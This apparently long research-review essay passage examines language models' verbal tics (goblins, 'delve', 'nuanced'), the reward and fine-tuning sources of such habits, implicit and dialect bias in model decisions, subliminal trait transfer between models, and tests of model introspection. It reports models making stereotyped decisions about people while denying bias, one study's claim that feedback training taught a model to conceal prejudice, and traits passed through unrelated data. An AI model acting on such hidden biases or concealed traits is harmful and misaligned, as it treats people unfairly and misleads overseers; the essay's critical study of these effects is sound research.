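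The instruction only masks the habit, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back. Someone who saw only Codex with its usual prompt would undercount the habit, and someone who saw only ChatGPT's Nerdy answers would think a prompt caused it.

### "Delve", "nuanced" and human raters

The other habit drew attention because it changed scientific writing. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study by Kobak and colleagues, who tracked vocabulary in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. From the excess of certain words, they estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. The estimate applies to the abstracts as a group and can't show how anyone wrote a particular one. It also doesn't explain why the models favour those words.

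People have also started using these words more. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found that "delve", "meticulous" and other words typical of ChatGPT rose abruptly in unscripted speech across 824,634 podcast episodes. In their experiment with 496 people, participants adopted some of a chatbot's words after a brief chat with it. Recent human text is therefore a poor baseline for measuring a model's word habits. If people start to say "delve" as often as models do, the comparison will no longer show the habit, even though the models have not changed.

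According to *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), Juzek and Ward's earlier work found no evidence that the architecture, the sampling method or the raw training data was responsible for word overuse, and left the role of human feedback open. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), they used a baseline from 2020. They split each of 9,853 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, in half. Two versions of a small model from Meta, Llama 3.2-3B Base and Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, then continued each first half. Only the instruct version had learned from human preferences.

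"Nuanced" showed the largest increase, 8,342%, from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the instruct model's. The verb "underscore" went from 4.3 to 124.9. These percentages can be misleading when the base model rarely used a word. Its text ran to 2.3 million words, so it used "nuanced" only once or twice, and another one or two uses would have roughly halved the percentage. "Radar" also ranks near the top, but only because several abstracts were about radar and the instruct model kept to the subject. The general direction still seems reliable, because of the 814 words that the instruct model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also significantly more frequent than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

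This comparison shows that something between base and instruct changed the vocabulary. To find out whether human raters could have caused it, Juzek and Ward first gave every word a score for its increase, where opm stands for occurrences per million words:

LHF-Score(w) = (1/1000) × 100 × (opm in Instruct − opm in Base) / (opm in Base).

LHF stands for learning from human feedback. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores. "Revolutionize", up 1,160%, adds 1.16, while "of", up 2%, adds 0.002.

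Juzek and Ward then had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. They discarded versions outside 90 to 110 words, and any that contained one of 21 notorious words such as "realm", because raters might already have learned to dislike those. From the rest they picked 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of the same abstract, which averaged 7.2 and 1.7. The raters came from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, since AI companies often recruit feedback workers there. In the 4,039 ratings they kept, raters preferred the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

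The researchers excluded 187 of the 400 participants (46.8%), most of them for failing attention checks. They also dropped ratings that came too fast, leaving about half of a possible 8,000. Excluding careless raters makes sense in a study of taste, but nobody knows whether the people whose ratings train commercial models would have passed the same checks.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value suggests. Juzek and Ward report p < 0.01 from a chi-square test, which treats every rating as independent, although each participant supplied up to 20 ratings and each pair received about 135. Their second model, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs, estimates the preference at 0.524 with a z-value of 33.2. That z-value compares the estimate with zero, but the relevant comparison is with 0.5, the value expected if raters chose at random. The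 same figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, which makes the relevant z-value about 1.5 and the p-value about 0.13, so on this analysis the preference could well be due to chance.

"Nuanced" fits the hypothesis poorly. Raters chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained the word, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. A single "nuanced" adds 8.3 to a text's score, more than the average total for the high-scoring versions, so the formula gives the most weight to a word that these raters may have disliked. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after the fact. They suggest that the word stood out, as "delve" now does. If so, raters who had never seen a chatbot's prose might have judged differently.

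By a standard calculation, such a slight preference is too weak to cause such large increases. In reward models, the difference between two answers' rewards commonly equals the log odds that raters prefer one to the other, so a preference of 52.4% corresponds to a difference of log(0.524/0.476), or about 0.10. Training to the exact optimum with a penalty of β = 0.1 would then multiply the odds of the preferred abstract over the other by about 2.6. For a single extra "underscore" to become 29 times as likely, as in the Llama comparison, raters would have to prefer the text that contains it about 58% of the time. Real training differs from this calculation in many ways, but either actual feedback workers have stronger preferences than these participants or something besides their ratings contributed.

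### Reward and imitation

The overuse could also have other causes, because the instruct version of Llama had gone through instruction tuning, safety training and training to use tools. Juzek and Ward set these aside because none was known to cause overuse.

That was reasonable in 2025, but newer evidence makes it harder to defend. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 requests, such as "Name a tree". When the request was simply "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Frequency in ordinary text can't explain this, because the word ranks 113th by frequency among the 122 different answers the models gave. Parikh also examined three training pipelines with publicly released intermediate models. The largest single step toward the shared answers came with supervised fine-tuning, and later stages changed little. We therefore can't attribute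 a difference between base and instruct models to human feedback by default. However, choosing a word on request is different from writing an abstract, so this doesn't show that fine-tuning put "underscore" into Llama's prose.

Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest evidence about rewards in *Not X, but When*, a study of the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used this construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a human reference. The researchers took answers containing it and changed only the order, to "Y, not X". Even when a separate model had scored both versions as equal in quality, three reward models preferred the original in 73 to 78% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth showed a weaker preference for the original, and the fifth favoured the reordered version. Because the two texts differ so little, tone is a much less likely explanation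 here than in the goblin audit.

Peng and colleagues also found that both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization tended to make the construction more frequent in open models. The two sources are hard to distinguish. If developers fine-tune a model on answers from an earlier model trained with rewards, as happened with the goblins, a habit that began with a reward will look like imitation in the later model.

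### What the models could have reported

OpenAI compared answers with the rewards they had received. Codex helped as an outside observer, using records that a model in conversation doesn't have. Juzek and Ward worked from text and human ratings. None of these investigations found a cause by looking inside a network. The Nerdy reward is part of how the habit arose, and a model cannot recover that history by introspection.

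A model's failure to name that reward is therefore very weak evidence of a hidden attitude, because a model with only a verbal tic would be about as likely to fail as one with a concealed attitude to goblins. Success could also mislead, since a later model may have learned the story from OpenAI's post.

There seems to be no systematic record of anyone asking the affected models to explain the habit, and OpenAI reports no such test. The closest thing is a comment on the LessWrong post *goblin mode 24 hours later*. The commenter had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour. When it mentioned goblins, the commenter asked about them and said they were welcome. Goblins and tiny hats then "showed up every other turn in that thread". The comment doesn't include the model's explanation, and the commenter's approval is enough to account for the increase.

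### Goblins as a sign of playfulness

A word habit with a known history could still be a sign of something else in the model now, most obviously playfulness. The playful-sounding personalities mentioned goblins more often than the sober ones did, and the habit extended to raccoons and pigeons, which suggests a manner of writing more than an attachment to one word.

A fondness for goblins in particular seems unlikely. *goblin mode 24 hours later* reports a small test of GPT-5 through GPT-5.5, with ten runs per question. Asked for a favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.5 answered "garden" nine times and never "goblin". Asked whether goblins were good or bad, it chose "bad" every time, but with the Codex system prompt, which forbids talk of goblins, it chose "good" every time. The post takes the scarcity of goblins as evidence against an origin in feedback training, on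 the grounds that such training would have affected these answers. That doesn't follow if the training rewarded creature metaphors in playful explanations, because none of the questions called for one and the habit may appear only where one fits.

The transfer data don't show whether the models became more playful in general. Training under the Nerdy prompt may have made the model more playful everywhere, with goblins as one result, or it may have raised the probability of creature words and little else. Either would produce more goblins without the prompt, and OpenAI reports rates only for creature words. It would help to compare samples generated without the Nerdy prompt before and after that training, counting jokes and whimsical comparisons that contain no creatures. The answer affects how well OpenAI's remedy would work. Filtering creature words out of the training data would fix a habit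 limited to those words, but if the models had become more playful in general, it would remove the most visible sign and leave much of the playfulness.

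## Word choices that predict attitudes a model denies or cannot name

The goblins may reflect only a playful writing style. Research on social bias offers stronger evidence that word choices can correlate with a model's other behavior. In some experiments, a model's words matched its decisions about people even though it rejected the stereotype when asked.

### Julia, Ben and a list of words

By the usual tests, GPT-4 was hardly biased at all. When a question about two people gave too little information for an answer, it said so 98% of the time, and it overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tried a less direct method. They borrowed it from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists infer people's associations from how quickly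 they sort words. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so the researchers had models write down the associations. A typical prompt lists words such as "wedding", "salary" and "office" and asks the model to put either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that fit the female stereotype) + (share of Ben's words that fit the male one) − 1.

A score of 1 means that the model followed the stereotype throughout, 0 that it showed no leaning, and −1 that it reversed the stereotype. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl" and seven to "boy". Five of the subjects assigned to "girl" were humanities and five of those assigned to "boy" were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another answer, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Across eight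 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, the average score leaned toward the stereotype for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

In the matching decision task, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, then recommends one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. The models also favoured the stereotype here in 19 of 21 cases, although the effects were smaller.

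To find out whether the words predicted the decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks, one after the other, in a single prompt. They fitted a logistic regression:

log odds of a stereotyped decision = a + 0.986 × bias.

Each extra unit of bias multiplies the odds of a stereotyped decision by exp(0.986), or 2.68, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1 to 3.4. (The paper presents 2.68 as a multiplier of the probability, but it multiplies the odds.) If GPT-4 made stereotyped decisions half the time at a bias score of 0, it would make them about 73% of the time at a score of 1 and 60% of the time at 0.43, the score for the school subjects. Embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words, predicted the decisions less well, though they came from other OpenAI models because GPT-4's own were not available.

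This link is real but moderate, and the design leaves its cause open. The word list was already in the context when GPT-4 made its decision, so it may have pushed the decision toward the stereotype. Bai and colleagues combined the tasks to pair each score with a decision. They could have avoided the problem by running the tasks in separate conversations and comparing averages for each stereotype. They also acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the word lists. For example, giving Ben the management workshop is not very different from writing "management – Ben".

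The decision also doesn't contradict GPT-4's statements about women and management. Somebody has to lead each workshop, and assigning Ben the one on management doesn't imply that Julia would lead it badly. Only a tendency over many such pairs shows a leaning, and the leaning was smaller when the researchers asked about one person at a time. GPT-4 then approved of women studying science 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities.

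GPT-4 largely failed to notice the bias when the researchers had it review its own responses. But *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word associations when asked in a follow-up prompt to reconsider. Neither result is much evidence about introspection, since any reader could look for the bias in the word list.

### Adjectives for a speaker

The sharpest contrast between a model's word choices and its stated views comes from a study of dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested older models, from GPT-2 to the GPT-4 of 2023. They adapted the matched-guise technique, in which people hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, such as one that begins "I be so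 happy when I wake up", with translations into Standard American English, as well as unpaired tweets in both dialects. They put each tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. They then compared the same adjective's probability in two contexts, whereas the word preference defined earlier compares two words in one context.

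GPT-4 associated speakers of African American English most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The dialect also affected models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where a defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of other defendants. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the others. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

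Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, to find out whether such training reduces the prejudice. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of the dialect, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers concluded that the training had taught the model to conceal its racism.

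These figures do not establish that a model conceals a judgement. A model would conceal a judgement if it represented the judgement while stating the opposite, and the experiment did not look for such a representation. A simpler explanation that fits the figures is that training changed only the answers to prompts that mention race. The two sets of adjectives also may not conflict. One describes a group and the other describes the writer of a particular tweet, so they conflict only if the model connects the dialect with the group. Hofmann and colleagues do report evidence against the idea that the models simply judge any dialect or any departure from standard English negatively.

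Later work has also found that models judge dialect unfavourably, but the contrast with their stated views is less well supported. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) tested newer models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, for social bias more generally, and again found little stereotyping when it asked directly and a good deal when it asked indirectly. But when *Aligning to What?* (2025) repeated the matched-guise test, every model also described African Americans unfavourably when the prompt named the group.

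In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and a small GPT-4 model on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. They rated the African American English versions less favourably, and the gap grew when both versions appeared side by side. Bai and colleagues also found more bias in comparisons than in single judgements. The gap grew further when the prompt named the dialect, which Kondapally and colleagues present as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' findings. The two results may be compatible, though, because Kondapally and colleagues attached the label to a tweet, whereas Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans without showing a tweet.

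Kondapally and colleagues then fine-tuned models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap for some traits when the models rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement did not carry over reliably to comparisons. If a single attitude caused both kinds of rating, correcting it should have improved both. This suggests either that the training did not change such an attitude or that the models have several separate rating habits.

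These results may not describe today's leading models well. The models that Kondapally and colleagues tested date from 2024, and many newer ones write out reasoning before they answer. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), such reasoning lowers implicit bias in some cases but not others. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends the dialect method to decisions about housing and adds two Nigerian varieties of English. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian versions of the paper's 260 sentences, so they reflect what a model has learned about those varieties as well as how people speak them.

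### Recognizing a model by its wording

A pattern of words can also identify the model that produced it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a text. They don't need a conspicuous favourite word like "goblin", because many slight preferences add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that each word of an answer shifts the log odds between two candidate models by 0.03 on average, and that the words are independent. A single word would be almost useless as evidence, but 200 words would shift the log odds by 6, making one candidate about 400 times as likely as the other.

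People's writing style can also identify them without expressing their attitudes. The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023), a bibliography that the writer Gwern keeps up to date, lists several posts from 2026 about Claude Opus 4.7 recognizing human authors from their prose. A reader who recognizes an author by their semicolons may already know the author's politics, even if the semicolons don't express them.

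A correlation across a handful of models is weak evidence that a word preference and an attitude are linked. Suppose one model favours "walk" and gives cautious financial advice, while another favours "move" and gives bold advice. Across the two models, "walk" predicts caution perfectly, but so does every other difference between them, even their use of dashes, because each one identifies the model. Better evidence would be that, within one model, the attitude grows stronger in the contexts where the word preference does, or that changing one also changes the other.

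### Traits that pass through numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) described an effect, which they called subliminal learning, that makes reading a model's output look even less reliable. A teacher model with some trait writes data unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers, and a student model trained on the data acquires the trait anyway. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the effect as one in which the data never mention the trait. Reading the lists for their meaning would therefore not reveal it.

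The effect failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. That is a valuable clue, because if the numbers had some hidden meaning, a student built on another base should be able to learn it too. The usual explanation rests on a short calculation. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, θ, and that the teacher then acquires its trait through a small change, δ, so that its weights become θ + δ. Let J be the matrix that says how much each of the network's outputs changes with each weight. On any given text, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one small training step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJδ. To see whether this moves the student toward the teacher, multiply it by δ:

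δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, so to this approximation the step never leads away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the text was about. If the two models start from different weights, most of the difference between their outputs is unrelated to δ, and the same change in the weights would not produce the same trait in the student. The calculation covers only the direction of one small step, not how much of the trait the student will acquire after many steps.

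A model can therefore have a trait that leaves no readable sign in its text, or one whose sign is unrelated to it in meaning. For example, a change in the weights that makes a model fond of owls might also make it slightly more likely to write "walk", because the same weights affect both. Someone who tried to infer the trait from the meaning of "walk" would arrive at a theory about bodies and miss the fondness for owls.

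### Reactions to a late bus

Wu and colleagues studied a case where the link from words to attitudes is easier to follow. They used psychiatrist Aaron Beck's cognitive model, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Beck, a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes what a person thinks in the moment, notices, remembers and attempts. The researchers asked whether a language model trained only on the momentary thoughts would acquire the rest of this pattern.

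The researchers began with everyday situations, such as a late bus, and had GPT-4o write a brief first-person reaction to each one for each of six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three positive counterparts. This gave about 343 reactions per belief, at most 1.2% of which contained words that named the belief. The researchers fine-tuned ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, separately on each set. They then gave the models a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. Instead of having a model write an answer, they took the reply with the highest average log probability per token as its choice. The test therefore measures a preference between sentences, much as the opening example measures one between words.

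Five parts of the questionnaire asked about matters absent from the training prompts, such as general statements about oneself, ways of coping and explanations of events. On these, the models chose each belief 16.7% of the time on average before training, and chose the trained belief 31 to 41% of the time afterward. General gloom or cheerfulness explains only part of this increase, because the trained belief accounted for 46 to 52% of the choices that shared its negative or positive tone, compared with the 33% expected if the models didn't distinguish the three beliefs with that tone. (The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".) Training on neutral reactions to the same situations did not produce the shift. Repeating familiar phrases doesn't fully explain it either, since the third of the test items least similar to the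 training text still shifted by 15 points.

The training also affected tasks outside the questionnaire. Wu and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an added option. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable gave this option an average probability of 10 to 20%, compared with 3 to 4% for models trained on the opposite belief. The two versions were about equally accurate without the option, so a difference in knowledge doesn't explain the gap. The models can't simply have picked up the phrase from the training data either. It occurred in four of the 343 reactions of someone who felt incapable and in five of those of someone who felt worthless, but training on the latter had a smaller effect on this task.

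To look for a shared source, the researchers measured how training had changed the activations on questions about momentary thoughts. They then added that change to the activations of a model without that training as it answered the questionnaire. At the best settings, this reproduced 30 to 60% of the effect of training. Because nobody had trained this second model on the reactions, the result shows that a single pattern of activations can shift preferences in several areas at once. This is good evidence for the kind of multi-track disposition that a favourite word might reveal.

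It is less clear whether this amounts to a belief. When the researchers subtracted the score that each reply received after the empty prompt "Say something.", the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 22 or 23 points to 6, and the trained belief was no longer much more common than others of the same kind. So the model had mostly become likelier to produce incapable-sounding sentences in any situation, which is not how a person's beliefs usually work. Since "I don't know" is such a sentence, this broad preference might be enough to explain the withheld answers. The experiment with activations can't settle this, because the researchers measured its effect on the questionnaire and not on the factual questions.

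Wu and colleagues use "belief" only to mean a pattern of responses. The evidence for belief in that sense is strong, and the pattern makes the model less useful because it withholds answers it could have given correctly. The models also don't deny the trained belief, since their choices among general statements about themselves shifted 19 to 32 points toward it.

### Facts about the training text

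GPT-4's associations might only reflect the text it learned from. Jessica (2024), in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, made roughly this objection to an early version of the work on Julia and Ben. A language model learns a huge number of correlations from its training text, and developers want to keep most of them. For example, women do more yoga than men, at least in Western countries, and a model has to capture that to write realistic text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the responses to certain kinds of prompt, without any guarantee about the rest, so we should expect some prompts to bring out offensive correlations.

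These associations do seem to come from training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarizes research showing how this could happen for dialect. African American Language makes up only 0.007 to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and reward models often score text in it lower. But an association's origin doesn't settle what it does now. People also acquire associations from their surroundings, and we still attribute the resulting prejudices to them. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* notes that simple models of word meaning, built only from which words occur together, already show associations like those psychologists find in people.

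An association is more than a copy of the text if it affects what the model does in situations unlike those in the text. By this standard, the word lists are the weakest evidence, since the prompt asks for associations and the model supplies common ones. The workshop decisions are slightly stronger evidence, but stories in which the wife organizes the wedding would produce them too. The withheld answers are the strongest of the three, because the training reactions contained no factual questions.

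Wu and colleagues also varied how they presented the reactions. Choices in Llama-3.1-8B shifted by 22 points toward the trained belief when the sentences appeared as the model's own replies, and by 11 points when the same sentences appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. The models learned to predict the sentences about equally well in both formats, so the difference shows that the statistics of the sentences don't determine the result on their own. The formats differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model speaking as "I".

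### Patterns found after the fact

Somebody who already suspects an attitude will find words to match. An observer who compares twenty favourite words with twenty possible attitudes has 400 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about twenty of them will appear related even if none is. Jessica also points out that researchers have no agreed way to sample prompts, so it isn't hard to construct a situation in which the effect is large.

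The remedy is to name the word, the behaviour and the direction of the effect before looking at the results. Wu and colleagues did something close to this by recording, before they ran each task, which pair of beliefs should affect it most. As predicted, models trained on incapable reactions said "I don't know" more often, and those trained on worthless reactions were less likely to state a need of their own. Both effects were clear in all five sets of trained models. The predictions for many of the other 15 measures did less well. Conformity to a wrong answer didn't change, and models with positive beliefs were more willing to accept an unfavourable division in a negotiation, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The negotiation result counts as a failed prediction because they had recorded their expectation beforehand. Otherwise, they could easily have explained it by saying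 that people who feel secure are more generous.

For "walk", the observer might predict that a model which pictures travellers as having bodies will allow for tiredness even in travellers that cannot tire. One could test this by asking the model to plan a day of deliveries for a robot on wheels and measuring the length of the breaks it schedules. Counting words such as "tired" would be a worse measure, because the model may simply tend to write about tiredness. The observer would expect longer breaks for the robots and routes that the model had strongly favoured "walk" for in stories, when it is asked in a fresh conversation to write their timetables.

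Even if that succeeded, some feature of the stories might produce both the word and the breaks. Researchers could test this more directly by intervening on an open model. They could take the average difference in activations between contexts that favour "walk" and contexts that favour "move", and add it to the model's activations while it plans the deliveries. If the breaks grew longer, and a random change of the same size had no such effect, then whatever distinguishes the "walk" contexts inside the network would also influence the planning. If only the verbs in the timetable changed, the researchers would have found only a preference for a word.

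## Whether models know which word they would choose

An observer can measure how strongly a model prefers "walk" by computing the log odds or sampling many answers, but asking the model would be easier. "Which word would you write here?" is also a simpler question than "Why did you write it?", because the model doesn't have to explain causes and the observer can check its answer against its probabilities. If models could report their word preferences, we would have some reason to take their other self-reports seriously. If they couldn't, they might still know other things about themselves, since people also know their opinions better than their verbal habits.

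### What counts as introspection

A model's correct prediction of its own word choice doesn't show that it introspected. A model that says it would write "walk" after "When the rain stopped they began to" may only know what most English writers would put there. Researchers have tried to define introspection in a way that excludes such knowledge, but they disagree about how much else to exclude.

Comșa and Shanahan give the most permissive definition of introspection. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. The account of writing the elephant poem does not qualify, because its most likely source is other people's accounts of writing poems. They do count a case in which Gemini 1.0 Pro estimated its own temperature. When they asked only for an estimate, the model usually replied that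 it had no temperature. It did better when it first wrote a sentence and then judged it. At a low temperature it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high temperature it wrote of hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan present these as examples and did not measure how often the model was right.

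Song, Lederman and colleagues reply with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person reads it and correctly reports a fever. The state of the body caused the reading and the reading caused the report, but the person did not introspect. In the temperature experiments that Song, Lederman and colleagues ran, outside models did no better than chance, even though they knew whether the prompt had asked for a factual or a crazy sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) is therefore misleading when it summarizes these experiments as showing that an outside model can read the thermometer too.

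On the permissive definition, a model could introspect on its preference for "walk" by rereading its own text and counting, because the preference caused the words and the words caused the report. But Comșa and Shanahan point out that a model can take over another model's conversation and continue it as its own. If the other model had written "walk" a dozen times, the new one would presumably report a preference for "walk" that it doesn't have. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that genuine introspection rules out this kind of mistake, because a person who introspects on a thought cannot be wrong about whose thought it is. She also argues that language models lack the lasting subject that introspection requires. If she is right about that, no experiment on word choice could show introspection in the full sense, though it would still be worth knowing whether the reports are accurate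 and where they come from.

Other definitions require privileged access, meaning information about itself that a model has and an equally capable observer could not get from the same inputs and outputs. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) use a stronger model, M2, as the observer. A model M1 knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" does not count as introspection because many models could work it out. "I am GPT-4o" probably does not count either, because the developer is likely to have put it in the training data or the prompt. An example that would count is M1 correctly reporting that it writes "walk" three times in four when M2 predicts something else.

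This definition concerns what others can find out and leaves open how M1 arrives at its answer. If the training text favours "walk" by three to one, M2 may be able to predict M1's preference from the text. M1's report then doesn't count as introspection, even if M1 read the preference from its own activations. M2's failure to predict the preference wouldn't prove introspection either, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, because the preference might still follow from the training data.

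Song, Lederman and colleagues instead define introspection as a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party without special knowledge could use with equal or less computation. When a vendor hides the probabilities, an outsider needs dozens of runs to estimate the preference for "walk", so a model that stated it accurately in one short answer would be introspecting. With an open model, the outsider can run the network once over the context and read both probabilities. No self-report could be more reliable than that, and producing one takes at least as much computation. Whether a model can introspect on its word preferences would then depend on what the vendor publishes. The definition works better for states that take a lot of computation to extract, such as a representation of travellers as having bodies.

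Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider privileged access necessary but not sufficient for introspection. Everything a network computes uses its internal states, even when it classifies a film review as positive, and nobody concludes from this that it introspects. They therefore also require second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation about the state the model uses for the ordinary task. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size could be reliable without meeting this requirement.

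Suppose a model answers the question about "walk" by internally continuing the sentence and noting which word comes up. It uses its own weights, so it may have privileged access, but it represents people setting off after the rain, not its own preference. For Singh and colleagues, introspection would also require a state that represents the model's leaning toward "walk". We can't tell from the answers alone whether the model has such a state, because it could give the same answers without one. Singh and colleagues accept that other accounts of introspection are easier to satisfy. On one such account, people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true, which is rather like finding out which word you would write by starting the sentence.

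Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau require a report to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does, and grounded, meaning that the state that causes the behaviour also causes the report. This is the most useful standard for an observer puzzled by "walk", because it concerns where the answer comes from, not what outsiders could have worked out. A researcher could test whether a report is grounded by changing the state that makes the model favour "walk" and checking whether the report changes with it. The standard must also require the link between state and report to run inside the network, because otherwise a model that counted the "walks" in its own text would qualify.

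### Knowledge that comes from the input

A model can appear to detect its own activations when it is only using information about the text. Singh and colleagues found this when they re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and others, who had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations. After seeing some sentences with their group labels, the model labeled new ones with some success, which looked like knowledge of its internal states.

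Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same task, using only the embeddings of the input words, before any of the network's layers had processed them. When the groups were based on the main directions of variation in the activations, these classifiers matched or beat the models. In another version of the experiment, the groups were based on a direction that separated sentences about wrongdoing from others. When the researchers shuffled the wrongdoing labels before finding the direction, so that it no longer corresponded to anything in the sentences' meaning, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell almost to the level expected from always choosing the more common label. The models had probably worked out what the sentences in a group had in common.

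A context about a footpath makes a model more likely to choose "walk", and it also gives any reader a good reason to predict that word. The model's reports of its preferences can therefore match those preferences over hundreds of such contexts without either depending on the other. To test for introspection, the reports should be compared with predictions from another model that understands the contexts just as well.

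### Asking for a preference between two words

Song and colleagues had made this comparison for pairs of words before the temperature study, and their test is the closest to the case of "walk" and "move". They used 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without training them for the task. They measured a model's preference between two words, w₁ and w₂, in the usual way, as the difference between the words' log probabilities.

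To get the reported preference, they put the context and both words into a question with numbered options. Some prompts asked which word was the better continuation, while others asked "Which word are you more likely to produce". After the words "My answer is", they recorded the probabilities of "1" and "2". A model may favour an option because of its position, so they asked each question in both orders. If prompt p₁ lists w₁ first and prompt p₂ lists it second, then

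reported preference = ½ [(log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)) + (log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂))].

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives "1" a probability of 0.8 and "2" a probability of 0.2 when "walk" comes first. When "walk" comes second, it gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "2" a probability of 0.4. The two log ratios for "walk" are 1.39 and −0.41, and their average, 0.49, is the reported preference. The model favors "walk" but also favors whichever option comes first, and averaging removes most of that second effect. The measured preference for "walk" in the opening example was 1.10. The model's answers could be consistently less extreme than its probabilities and still be informative, so Song and colleagues looked at how closely the reported and measured preferences correlated across many contexts.

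The researchers built four sets of 1,000 contexts. The first two consisted of sentences from Wikipedia and from October 2024 news articles, with the last word removed. Models chose between the real last word and another word of about the same frequency, such as "marriage" or "fielder" in a sentence about Van Gogh proposing. They nearly always favoured the real word, both in their probabilities and in their answers, but this agreement mainly shows that they know English. The third set replaced every word of the news sentences with another of the same part of speech, and the fourth consisted of random words. Neither had a right answer, so a model could rely less on common knowledge.

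### Near-identical models as a control

A model's answers and its probabilities come from the same training, so even without access to its probabilities, a model should predict its own preferences better than those of a very different model. The most informative comparison is with a model that has almost the same preferences. The OLMo-2 family includes such models at two sizes, each with three versions trained on the same data in different orders and one with averaged weights. If a model's reports matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of another version, the reports would seem to draw on information specific to that model.

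The table gives the average correlation of an OLMo model's reported preferences with the other OLMo models' measured preferences and with its own.

| Contexts | Other OLMo models' preferences | Its own preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| News | 0.395 | 0.398 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | 0.161 |
| Random words | 0.180 | 0.188 |

The differences all favour the model's own preferences, but they are tiny and none comes close to statistical significance.

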